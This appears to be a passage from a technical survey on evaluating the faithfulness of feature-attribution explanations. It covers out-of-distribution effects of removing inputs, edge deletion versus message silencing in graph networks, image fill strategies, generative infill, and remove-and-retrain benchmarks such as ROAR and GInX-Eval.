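By 2020, researchers working on Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among an input's features, already disagreed about what "reliance" should mean in such cases. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that a model is a mechanism whose inputs an experimenter can set at will, so to learn what it uses, the experimenter should change one input and hold the others fixed, even if the combination never occurs in reality. They recommended drawing the changed value from that feature's overall distribution. In the example, removing thermometer 1 this way lowers the average output from 1 to 0.5, and removing thermometer 2 leaves it unchanged.

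Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. In their credit risk example, an applicant wants to know how changing the application would change the output of the lender's model, which calls for an explanation true to the model. In their biological discovery example, if two genes always rise and fall together, it matters little to a biologist which one the model used, and an explanation true to the data would divide the credit between the two genes.

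Both positions have a practical basis. If thermometer 1 breaks, only a model that uses it will fail, and a score that is the same for both thermometers wouldn't reveal which model is at risk. But as long as both thermometers work, a model that uses the first and a model that uses the second give identical outputs every day, so any test that distinguishes them has to use readings that don't occur.

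The 188-compound MUTAG set comes close to this example. Every molecule in it is a nitro compound, so any real molecule of this kind that shares the rest of a one-nitro molecule must also have a nitro group. Usually, then, g will be close to the original output and the first bracket close to 0. Under the data distribution, the group's presence adds almost no information to the rest of the molecule, even if the model's output drops sharply when the group is removed.

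The choice also determines whether the score for the invented house classifier is an error. By Janzing and colleagues' standard, the classifier depends on the graph having 20 edges, so a Fid+ of 1 for removing ten irrelevant edges is correct. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes houses from rings in the data would call the same score misleading.

Hooker and colleagues objected that when an input is unfamiliar, it is unclear whether a fall in performance comes from lost information or from the shift in distribution. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the features changed the output. A model whose training distribution included the reduced input would be a different model.

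They still reject unfamiliar inputs because they think people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose BERT, a widely used language model, learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the evaluator removes a word by replacing it with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every importance score then depends on the output for the placeholder, which never had a sentiment label in training. One training run might give the placeholder a positive probability of 0.9, and another might give it 0.2. If both runs give "excellent" 0.95, the word's importance is 0.05 in the first run and 0.75 in the second, though the two models may agree on every real word.

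This is a good argument against trusting the size of such a score. But the data fit either thermometer equally well, and the model came to use thermometer 1 by chance during training. Taken strictly, the argument would therefore also discount the model's use of thermometer 1, which an auditor may still want to know about.

### Masked text

Hase and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of losing information from the effect of the artificial input. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, from different random starting points, on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, where it is to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same words, so differences between the methods can't come from the amount of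 information lost. In terms of the identity, f(x) and g stay fixed and only the second bracket varies.

Accuracy varied a good deal with the method used to replace words. With BERT on SST-2, replacing words with zeros was up to 10.45 points less accurate than using the mask token. The method closest to computing g, which averages the output over words that another language model fills in, was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. Plausible replacements are evidently hard to produce when much of the sentence is missing.

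Hase and colleagues then trained models on ordinary sentences together with copies that had most of their words removed. Accuracy on reduced inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. They also compared explanation scores with and without this training, using language-model counterparts of Fid+ and Fid− that average over several explanation sizes. One method they scored was random search, which tries many random explanations and keeps the one with the best score.

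| Data set and score | Method | Standard model | Model trained on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Fid+ | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ, Fid+ | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| SNLI, Fid+ | Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI, Fid− | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. LIME explains a model's output by hiding random parts of the input many times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Random search scored higher than LIME on the standard model, but lower on the model trained with reduced inputs, although both margins are small compared with the uncertainty. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make the scores easier to exploit, because it is easier to find some set of words that moves the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

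The two columns describe different models, a weakness that they themselves raised against Hooker's argument. A model trained on inputs with words removed may rely on more of the words, so that removing any few of them has less effect. Some of the fall from 55.8 to 31.6 could reflect this rather than the removal of an artefact. The small change in Fid+ on SNLI also shows that the effect depends heavily on the task. The claim that the random starting point has an influence rests on argument and on earlier findings about neural networks, since the main experiments compare removal and training methods and don't isolate that influence.

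### Crossword puzzles in blacked-out photographs

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) were able to see what an image classifier mistook reduced inputs for. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, in three orders: random, most relevant first and least relevant first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 but could omit them for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, because a transformer processes an image as a set of patches and accepts a smaller set.

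As patches were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. A grid of black squares looks something like a crossword. With a quarter of the image removed, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, so lost information can't be the main reason for these changes. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

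Jain and colleagues then ran what was in effect a deletion test on LIME explanations. For each model, they compared four rankings: the model's own explanation, one from a copy with a different random start, one from the other type of network, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a model's own explanation from a random ranking. On ViT-S, the model's own explanation changed the predictions most, followed by the copy's, and the other two had little effect.

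The bias affects how explanations are generated as well as how they are scored. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked patches agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would.

The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. The bias was much smaller than for ResNet-50 but larger than when they left the patches out, so both the architecture and the method of removal matter. A stable prediction is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the output equals g, because a model could also be stable if it is overconfident about fragments.

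### A paper that sets fidelity aside

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* concerns graph networks that first select an explanation and then base the prediction on it. If such a network receives its own explanation as input, it may select different edges. The paper proposes lowering the scores of edges whose importance changes between the two passes. This improved agreement with annotated explanations in all 16 combinations of four networks and four data sets, but results were mixed for Fid−, the share of predictions that change when the model receives only the explanation. With one network on the mutagenicity data, agreement rose from 91.7% to 93.1%, while Fid− worsened from 0.37% to 1.22%.

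The paper therefore reports fidelity but rests its main case on the annotations, for two reasons. The first is distribution shift. The paper considers Fid+ the more affected score for these networks, because their training includes selected subgraphs but never what is left after removing them. At high sparsity, size alone would suggest the reverse, so which inputs are familiar to a model depends on how it was trained. The second reason is that Fid− favours overly large explanations. The network with the 0.37% score had an average edge weight of 89%, so it kept most of the graph.

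One check supports the first reason, but unevenly. After the adjustment, a network called CAL changed its prediction on 17.6% of BA-2Motifs graphs. Retraining only its final classifier for ten rounds, without changing the explanations, reduced this share to 1.5%. With two other designs for the underlying graph network, the same retraining reduced it only from 36.5% to 32.0% and from 31.2% to 29.6%.

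Relying on annotations also favors the proposed method, which can only lower edge scores and so tends to score worse on a measure that rewards keeping more of the graph. Agreement with annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, though the paper cites earlier checks which found that networks of this kind use the annotated edges on these four data sets.

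## Ways to remove an edge, a pixel or a region

How far a reduced input falls from the training distribution depends partly on how the evaluator removes parts of it. An evaluator can delete an edge from a graph, or keep the edge but let it carry no information. In a photograph, the evaluator can make a patch black, white or grey, blur it, or use a second model to fill it with plausible content. Some networks can also process the image without the patch. Two evaluators with the same model, ranking and sparsity can therefore get different curves, and may prefer different explainers.

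### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Suppose a node receives the messages 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours and averages them, and the model outputs that average. An evaluator removes the edges that carry 3 and 6.

| Operation | Calculation | Output | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3 + 6 + 9) / 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Delete both edges | 9 / 1 | 9 | −3 |
| Silence both messages | (0 + 0 + 9) / 3 | 3 | 3 |

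After deletion, the node averages over one neighbour's message, while after silencing it averages over three messages, two of which are 0. Fid+ has opposite signs in the two tests, so the same two edges seem to lower the output in one test and raise it in the other.

Di Mauro and colleagues call deletion "structural deletion" and silencing "message suppression". Deletion changes the graph, so the model recomputes everything that depends on its edges, such as the degrees in a GCN and the attention weights in a GATv2. Silencing computes those quantities on the intact graph and then sets the chosen messages to zero. In the earlier GCN example, deleting the carbon atom's bond raised the other bond's coefficient from 0.29 to 0.33, while silencing it would have left the coefficient at 0.29.

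Deletion and silencing measure different things, so neither is right in general. Deletion shows what the model outputs for a molecule without the bond, while silencing shows what the message along the bond contributes when the rest of the computation keeps its original weights. Both can also take the model outside its training distribution, since deletion may create a molecule that makes no chemical sense and silencing may create internal values that never arose in training.

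Users of standard software may make this choice without noticing. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* runs the model on the original list of edges, once with the explainer's mask and once with one minus the mask. The library multiplies each finished message by its edge's weight, so the fidelity function silences edges rather than deleting them. Unless the user first converts fractional weights to zeros and ones, an edge with a weight of 0.7 sends 70% of its message in the sufficiency test and 30% in the necessity test, so neither test fully keeps or removes it.

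A third option is to remove a node's features and keep all its edges. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* does this when it scores subgraphs, arguing that graph networks are very sensitive to changes in structure. But in later layers, a node without features can still pass on what it receives from its neighbours. In BA-2Motifs, every node has the same features and only the shape of the motif distinguishes the classes, so removing the features of the nodes in a house motif leaves its shape in the graph.

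*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) compares node deletion with feature replacement on 15 molecules of at most 14 atoms each. It fits a compact formula to a graph network's output for different subsets of atoms, then checks the resulting importance scores against exact ones. The scores for pairs of atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with the exact values when absent atoms received average features, and 0.886 when they were deleted from the graph (1 means the same pattern of scores). The paper attributes the difference to deletion changing the routes along which messages travel, which makes the output vary less smoothly from one subset to the next.

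### When deletion and silencing agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and silencing give the same output if every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must leave the combined message unchanged, which is true of a sum but not of an average. Second, the coefficient on each message must not depend on which other edges exist. A GIN meets both because it sums messages with coefficients of 1. A GCN or GATv2 fails the second condition, and a network that averages its messages fails the first.

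The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the messages in the first layer are the same. The surviving messages keep their coefficients, and the zeros from silenced edges add nothing. Every node therefore enters the second layer in the same state under both operations, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Neither operation removes nodes, so the final pooling step also receives the same states.

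An experiment with untrained networks tested how large the difference can get when a condition fails, using every possible set of removed edges in a small irregular graph. The networks included GraphSAGE, another common type of graph network, with both a sum and an average.

| Network | Zero messages change nothing | Coefficients ignore other edges | Largest gap in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
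| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, average | no | yes | 0.410 |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A node that multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then averages the results breaks both conditions, but the two effects cancel and leave an ordinary sum.

For layers that add up weighted messages, the gap at a node in the first layer has a simple form:

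gap = Σ (coefficient after deletion − original coefficient) × message

The sum includes only the surviving edges, because a removed edge contributes nothing under either operation. A bigger change in the coefficients doesn't always mean a bigger gap. For example, if two coefficients each rise by 2 and their messages are 1 and −1, the changes cancel and the gap is 0, whereas a single coefficient that rises by 1 with a message of 1 gives a gap of 1.

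### Building a ranking one way and testing it another

Many explainers also remove parts of the graph while building a ranking, so they too need a removal method. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether a ranking scores better when the evaluator removes edges the same way the explainer does.

Di Mauro and colleagues built two rankings of edges with integrated gradients, which puts a gate on every edge, opens the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate as they open. The scores sum to the difference in output between open and closed gates. In one version, the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention, so closing it works like deleting the edge, while in the other it scales the finished message, so closing it works like silencing the edge. They tested both rankings under both operations, which gave four areas under the Fid+ curve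 for each graph, each covering the removal of up to half of the edges.

The experiment covered nine data sets and 22 combinations of data set and network. Each combination had 40 trained models, from ten random starting points at each of four depths, and explanations were computed for up to 50 test graphs per model. Nine combinations used a GIN and served as controls. As the proof predicts, deletion and silencing agreed on all nine to within rounding error, with the largest gap in the target logit below 0.00001. Two of the other 13 combinations were left out because their models were barely better than guessing.

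The table shows results for five of the remaining 11. The "deletion test" column gives the area for the deletion-built ranking minus the area for the silencing-built one, and the "silencing test" column reverses the subtraction. In both columns, a positive number means that the ranking built with the same method as the test did better.

| Data set and network | Deletion test | Silencing test | Sum |
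|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

(BACE contains molecules that may inhibit an enzyme, and Synth-Dist consists of artificial graphs whose class depends on the distance between two houses.)

The sum measures the interaction, or how much the comparison between the rankings depends on the test. It was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of those, each ranking did better than the other on the test that matched how it was built. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the ranking built by silencing did better on both tests, but by a much larger margin under silencing. On BA-2Motifs the interaction was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064. It also changed with depth, from 0.43 for networks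 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

A benchmark that compares explainers can therefore favour those that remove edges the same way the evaluator does. Di Mauro and colleagues don't treat a larger area as proof of a better explanation. They recommend reporting which operation produced a score, and running both if the research question doesn't determine which to use.

The results also depend on the output and the unit of removal. When the margin between the target class and the rest replaced the logit, the interaction was positive in nine combinations, and each ranking scored best on its matching test in eight. When the probability replaced the logit, the counts stayed the same but the combinations changed. BA-2Motifs had a positive interaction, and SPMotif, a set of artificial graphs, no longer had a clear one.

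These results come from ranking one-way edges. The software stores each bond as two such edges, so an evaluator can cut the message from an oxygen atom to a nitrogen atom and leave the message in the other direction. When Di Mauro and colleagues joined the two directions into one bond and added their scores, each ranking won its matching test in all 11 combinations. On BA-2Motifs the interaction changed from −0.263 to 0.332, and its interval now excluded zero. An evaluator of molecules would usually want to remove whole bonds, and the evidence for a matching advantage is stronger in that case.

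The evidence from GNNExplainer is weaker. Di Mauro and colleagues built deletion and silencing versions of it, and each ranking did better on its matching test in only four of the 11 combinations. On BA-MultiShapes, the artificial dataset where integrated gradients had shown the largest interaction, each GNNExplainer ranking did better on the test that didn't match it. GNNExplainer often gave quite different rankings when restarted on the same graph, and longer training didn't reliably fix this, so these results may be poor evidence about the two constructions in general.

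A simpler comparison avoids part of this problem. They scored a single ranking under both operations, using the library's GNNExplainer, which silences messages, to produce it. The areas clearly differed in seven of the 11 combinations; silencing gave the larger area in five and deletion in two. The choice of operation therefore also affects scores for methods other than integrated gradients, but it is hard to predict which operation will give the larger area.

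### Fill colours

For images, the evaluator usually has to replace pixels. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides filters across the whole picture, so it can't accept an image with a hole in it, as Jain and colleagues explain. Common replacements are black, white, random noise, the average colour of the training images, and a blurred copy of the region. A more elaborate method, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise.

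Some replacements hide too little. Blurring a white sheep on a green meadow leaves a white blob on green, which may be enough for a classifier to recognise the sheep. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways to colour over segments of an image and measures how much the probability of the top class changes. Filling each segment with its own average colour was less effective than using one colour for all of them. A segment of blue sky, for example, stays blue. Dividing the image into more segments made the problem worse, because smaller segments are more uniform.

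Other replacements disturb the model even when they hide little. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show photographs in which they deleted randomly chosen pixels, blurred them or replaced them with average colours. Most of the content was still visible, yet both a ResNet and a vision transformer changed their predictions. Across four image classifiers, curves based on pixel deletion often failed to separate real explainers from a random ranking. Replacing pixels with average colours had the same problem on the three classifiers that were convolutional networks, and blurring had it on one of those three.

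The fill colour can also push a model's predictions towards a particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a transformer that classifies brain scans. When they blacked out patches, its predictions shifted towards "healthy", even if they spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely. A deletion curve for a scan with a tumour would then fall whichever patches the evaluator blacked out.

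### Skipping patches inside a transformer

A transformer can leave patches out without needing a fill colour. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and in every layer each token takes a weighted average of information from the others. The weights come from a softmax. An attention mask usually removes a patch before this softmax, so that its weight is 0 and the rest still add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the evaluator masks the first, the other weights become 0.6 and 0.4. In the terms used for graphs, this is deletion and not silencing. (Researchers face a similar choice inside language models, where they can replace an internal activation with zero or with its value on another input.)

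In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with three fill values on breast MRI scans. Their transformer classified each scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ranked the patches with six class-specific explainers and at random, removed them in steps of 5%, and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better.

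The black and white fill values were −10 and 10 on a normalised brightness scale, both outside the range of the test scans. The third fill value was the lowest brightness in each scan.

| Removal method | Random order | Best explainer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Scan's own minimum | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

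With black patches, the best explainer barely beat a random order, and their 95% intervals overlapped. The HiResCAM explainer scored 0.358, slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best explainers did far better than random.

Almost all of this change comes from the random order, whose score rose from 0.355 to 0.512 while the best score stayed about the same. Random removal takes out many irrelevant patches, so the confidence should stay fairly high for a while. Under black masking, the confidence evidently fell whichever patches were removed first. Poolpol and colleagues average the scores over the three classes, so if heavily blackened scans all led to the same three probabilities, the average would be a third (0.333) for any ranking. The black-masking scores, from 0.346 to 0.358, are all close to this value.

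Filling with the scan's own minimum brightness did nearly as well as attention masking. On a screen it could look the same as the artificial black, but real scans contain that brightness. Much of the problem in this study therefore came from an extreme fill value, which an evaluator could replace without changing the model's attention.

Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the order of the explainers depends on the removal method, but the evidence for this is weak for the top places. The explainer Gradient Attention Rollout ranked first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranked first with white and minimum-value patches, and the two tied under attention masking, but the intervals overlapped each time. The study also tested only one model, which classified 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues respond that an explanation should reflect what a model does, regardless of the model's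 accuracy.

A wide gap between explainers and a random order is a good sign, but it doesn't show that attention masking gives the right scores. A transformer trained with every patch present may respond oddly when half of them are missing. Sridhar and colleagues found that attention masks often left more bias than a simple correction of the model's output. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, has built-in handling of missing values, but using this feature increased the bias on two medical data sets.

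### Correcting the output afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues measure bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with random parts missing. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class frequencies, which is 0 when they are the same. If the model predicts "tumour" for half of the intact scans but only a tenth of those with parts missing, the divergence is 0.37.

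Their correction leaves both the model and the fill colour alone. It multiplies the logits by a small matrix and adds a constant to each:

corrected logits = W × logits + b

With two classes, W and b together have only six numbers. Sridhar and colleagues choose these so that the corrected output for a reduced input matches the class the model predicts for the intact one. The optimisation problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best overall. Since the bias grows with the share of the input removed, they recommend a separate correction for each share. These corrections often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans.

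In effect, the correction estimates how likely the original prediction was, given the logits for the reduced input. This resembles g from the earlier formula, the average output over real inputs that share the unremoved part, but it is much coarser because it uses only the logits. If two fragments produce the same logits, they get the same corrected output, even if one contains the tumour and the other doesn't. Sridhar and colleagues also fit the correction on inputs with randomly removed patches, whereas computing a fidelity curve involves removing the most important ones first.

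They report that LIME and a related explainer, SHAP, scored better on a version of Fid− after the correction. But the corrected model both produced those explanations and scored them, so the improvement doesn't show that the explanations describe the original model better.

### Removing information without leaving the distribution

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fill value can decide which explainer scores best, even when the model is a simple weighted sum. Suppose feature A has a value of 10 and a weight of 1, and feature B has a value of 1 and a weight of 3. The output is 10 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 13.

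| Removal method | Outputs if A goes first | Outputs if B goes first | Better deletion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the value to 0 | 3, then 0 | 10, then 0 | A first |
| Lower the value by 0.5 | 12.5, then 11 | 11.5, then 11 | B first |

When the model is a weighted sum, removing features by setting their values to zero favours explainers that rank features by value times weight, such as RISE, integrated gradients, and occlusion, which hides one feature at a time. Shifting every value by the same amount instead favours explainers that rank by weight alone, such as the plain gradient. Both rankings describe the model accurately, so the deletion score can't be used to judge which is more faithful without first defining removal.

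(Picard and colleagues' own second case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Adding positive noise raises the output by half the weight on average, so the lowest deletion score goes to the reverse of the order they give. Their order is correct if the noise lowers the values, as in the table. In both versions the best order depends only on the weights.)

They then compared more than 15 explainers of a ResNet50 using 11 replacements, including solid colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The explainers' ranking changed a great deal with the replacement under deletion, but less under insertion.

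Picard and colleagues argue that insertion is stable for a bad reason. It starts from an image made entirely of filler, and it may give high scores to explainers that quickly restore a normal-looking image, whatever the filler was. They measured how unfamiliar each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Steps where the images were far from the training data contributed 80% of insertion's score, whereas 80% of deletion's score came from steps that were mostly still close to the training data. Insertion was less stable on a vision transformer, so the pattern doesn't hold equally for all models.

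A good filler should remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the logits fell as the filler covered more of the image. None of the standard fillers did both well, because those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. Many also added information, since the network confidently assigned classes to images made only of filler.

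They propose a filler designed for each model. They start from an image with the average frequency content of the data set, meaning its typical mix of coarse and fine detail, and adjust how these details line up to bring every activation in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. The final layer then receives almost no input, so its output depends almost entirely on its built-in constants. The resulting image varies greatly between models, so a filler that is neutral for one network may not be neutral for another.

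This filler balanced removal and familiarity better than the standard ones, but the test partly measures what the filler was designed to achieve. Zero activations almost guarantee low logits, and the familiarity score also relies on internal activations. The filler is also optimised to be neutral as a complete image, while a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where the borders and the remaining content may change its effect. A stronger test would use the filler to score rankings of known quality and check whether the scores put them in the right order.

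### Generated infill

A generative model can fill the removed region with content that fits the rest of the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a generator to sample plausible content for the region based on the rest of the image, then runs the classifier on the completed image. The classifier's average output over many samples estimates g. With a perfect generator, the average Fid+ would measure only the effect of the lost information, without any effect from artificial inputs.

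Chang and colleagues compared six kinds of infill on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random regions missing. Random removal usually leaves enough of an object to recognise, so a good infill should keep the probability of the correct class high. Two generative models kept that probability higher than blur, noise or the average colour did.

Chang and colleagues also built an explainer that searches for important regions using infill, and tested it on 1,533 photographs. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with content from their strongest generator and counted how many pixels it took to lower the class score by a given amount. The explainer that used the same generator needed the fewest. They acknowledge that it may be better adapted to this test, the matching advantage Di Mauro and colleagues later measured on graphs. Versions that used weaker infills also beat those with blur or noise, so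 matching probably doesn't account for the whole result. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) put a generator into three existing explainers, and all three scored better on deletion and on locating objects.

Cohen and colleagues use infill only for the test. They prompt Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with the name of the classifier's second-choice class and use it to repaint the top-ranked 10% to 50% of the image. An explanation succeeds only if the prediction changes to that class, so irrelevant changes, such as a switch to "jigsaw puzzle", don't count. This test separated explainers from random rankings more clearly than deletion, blurring or average colours did.

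It also changed which method scored best on convolutional networks, from SmoothGrad in the older tests to Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from scattering its important pixels across the image, which makes the altered pictures look especially strange. Another possible reason is that their test averages the importance scores over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels badly. This averaging could blur a fine-grained ranking.

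The main drawback of generated infill is that the score depends on a second model, which has its own faults. Stable Diffusion can't draw some ImageNet classes well, so Cohen and colleagues leave those out. They also stop at 50% because, beyond that, Stable Diffusion often adds an object of the requested class. The classifier may then change its answer because of the new object, even if the hidden region had nothing to do with the original prediction. To guard against this, they give less credit if the explainer's importance map for the new image highlights the wrong areas, but this relies on the explainer they are trying to test.

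A generator that works well can cause a different problem by restoring the evidence that the evaluator removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, so the evaluator removes it. The generator then fills the gap with new snow to match the rest of the winter scene. The prediction stays the same, and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. If an explainer wrongly highlights the dog, the generator may replace it with more snow. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction, so two very different explanations would get similar deletion scores.

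For these reasons, Picard and colleagues want a filler that doesn't depend on the image, while Chang and colleagues want one that does. The choice again depends on whether the score should be true to the model or to the data. If snow and huskies nearly always appear together, an infill test correctly shows that the snow adds little information, but an auditor can't use it to tell whether the classifier will fail on a husky indoors.

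## Retraining the model on reduced inputs

Retraining makes the training data look like the reduced inputs, whereas the fillers described above make the reduced inputs look more like the training data. Once a model has trained on photographs full of grey patches, the patches are no longer unfamiliar, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from losing the information they hide. But the evaluator is then testing a different model from the one the explanations were produced for.

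### ROAR step by step

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explainer, the evaluator does the following:

1. Train a model on the original images, then rank the pixels of every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour of the data set.
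3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training until there are five models, and average their accuracies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

Accuracy should fall faster when the ranking is better. The resulting curve looks like a deletion curve, except each point comes from its own set of models. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists ten papers from 2019 to 2023 that use this or a similar retraining method.

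Random removal shows how much retraining matters. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original model's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new models trained on such images reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore can't explain most of the original model's drop in accuracy.

Another test of ROAR used artificial data in which the informative inputs are known. Each example has 16 numbers, and only four carry information about the class. An inverted ranking removes the 12 uninformative numbers first, so it should not lower accuracy until 75% of the numbers are gone. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until that point. Without retraining, it fell early, which made this worst possible ranking look fairly good.

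The formula for the data complicates this result:

number i = a(i) × signal / 10 + d(i) × shared noise + small error

For the 12 uninformative numbers, a(i) is 0. The shared noise is much larger than the signal, so a model can use these 12 numbers to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. If the original model does this, removing the 12 numbers disrupts its calculation. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative numbers alone. ROAR correctly shows that the task doesn't require the 12 numbers, but this doesn't mean that the original model ignored them.

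### Standard explainers against a random order

The main experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap and Food 101. Two control rankings, a random order and a Sobel filter, did not use the model. The Sobel filter ranks pixels by how sharply brightness changes around them. The table shows accuracy in percent after retraining with 90% of the pixels replaced, where lower is better.

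| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) all did worse than a random order. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every level of removal, but in their results guided backpropagation was slightly better than random at 10% removal on all three data sets.

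The last two methods in the table, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, generally did no better than a single gradient. Squaring a score discards its sign, so a pixel with strong evidence against the class ranks as high as one with strong evidence for it. Squaring alone lifted the three basic methods slightly above random, which leaves most of the improvement unexplained.

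Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show that this difference in shape can by itself have a large effect on accuracy after retraining. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds. Neither pattern used any information about a model, but with half of the image removed, retrained models were 71% accurate after the scattered removal and 28% accurate after the rectangle.

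They then blurred the importance maps of real explainers, which makes the removed regions more compact but can't add information about the model. In 76 of 81 comparisons, blurring lowered the retrained model's accuracy and so improved the ROAR score. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore score well partly because of the shape of the regions removed.

### GInX-Eval and its two scores

*GInX-Eval* adapts ROAR to graphs. It removes the top-ranked edges in steps of 10%, but instead of training each new model from scratch, it fine-tunes the original one, which means that it continues the training on the reduced graphs. It then measures accuracy on reduced test graphs. The GInX score at a removal share t is the resulting error rate:

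GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top share t of edges

A high score means that the removed edges carried information which the fine-tuned model couldn't recover from the rest. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to losses that come early:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

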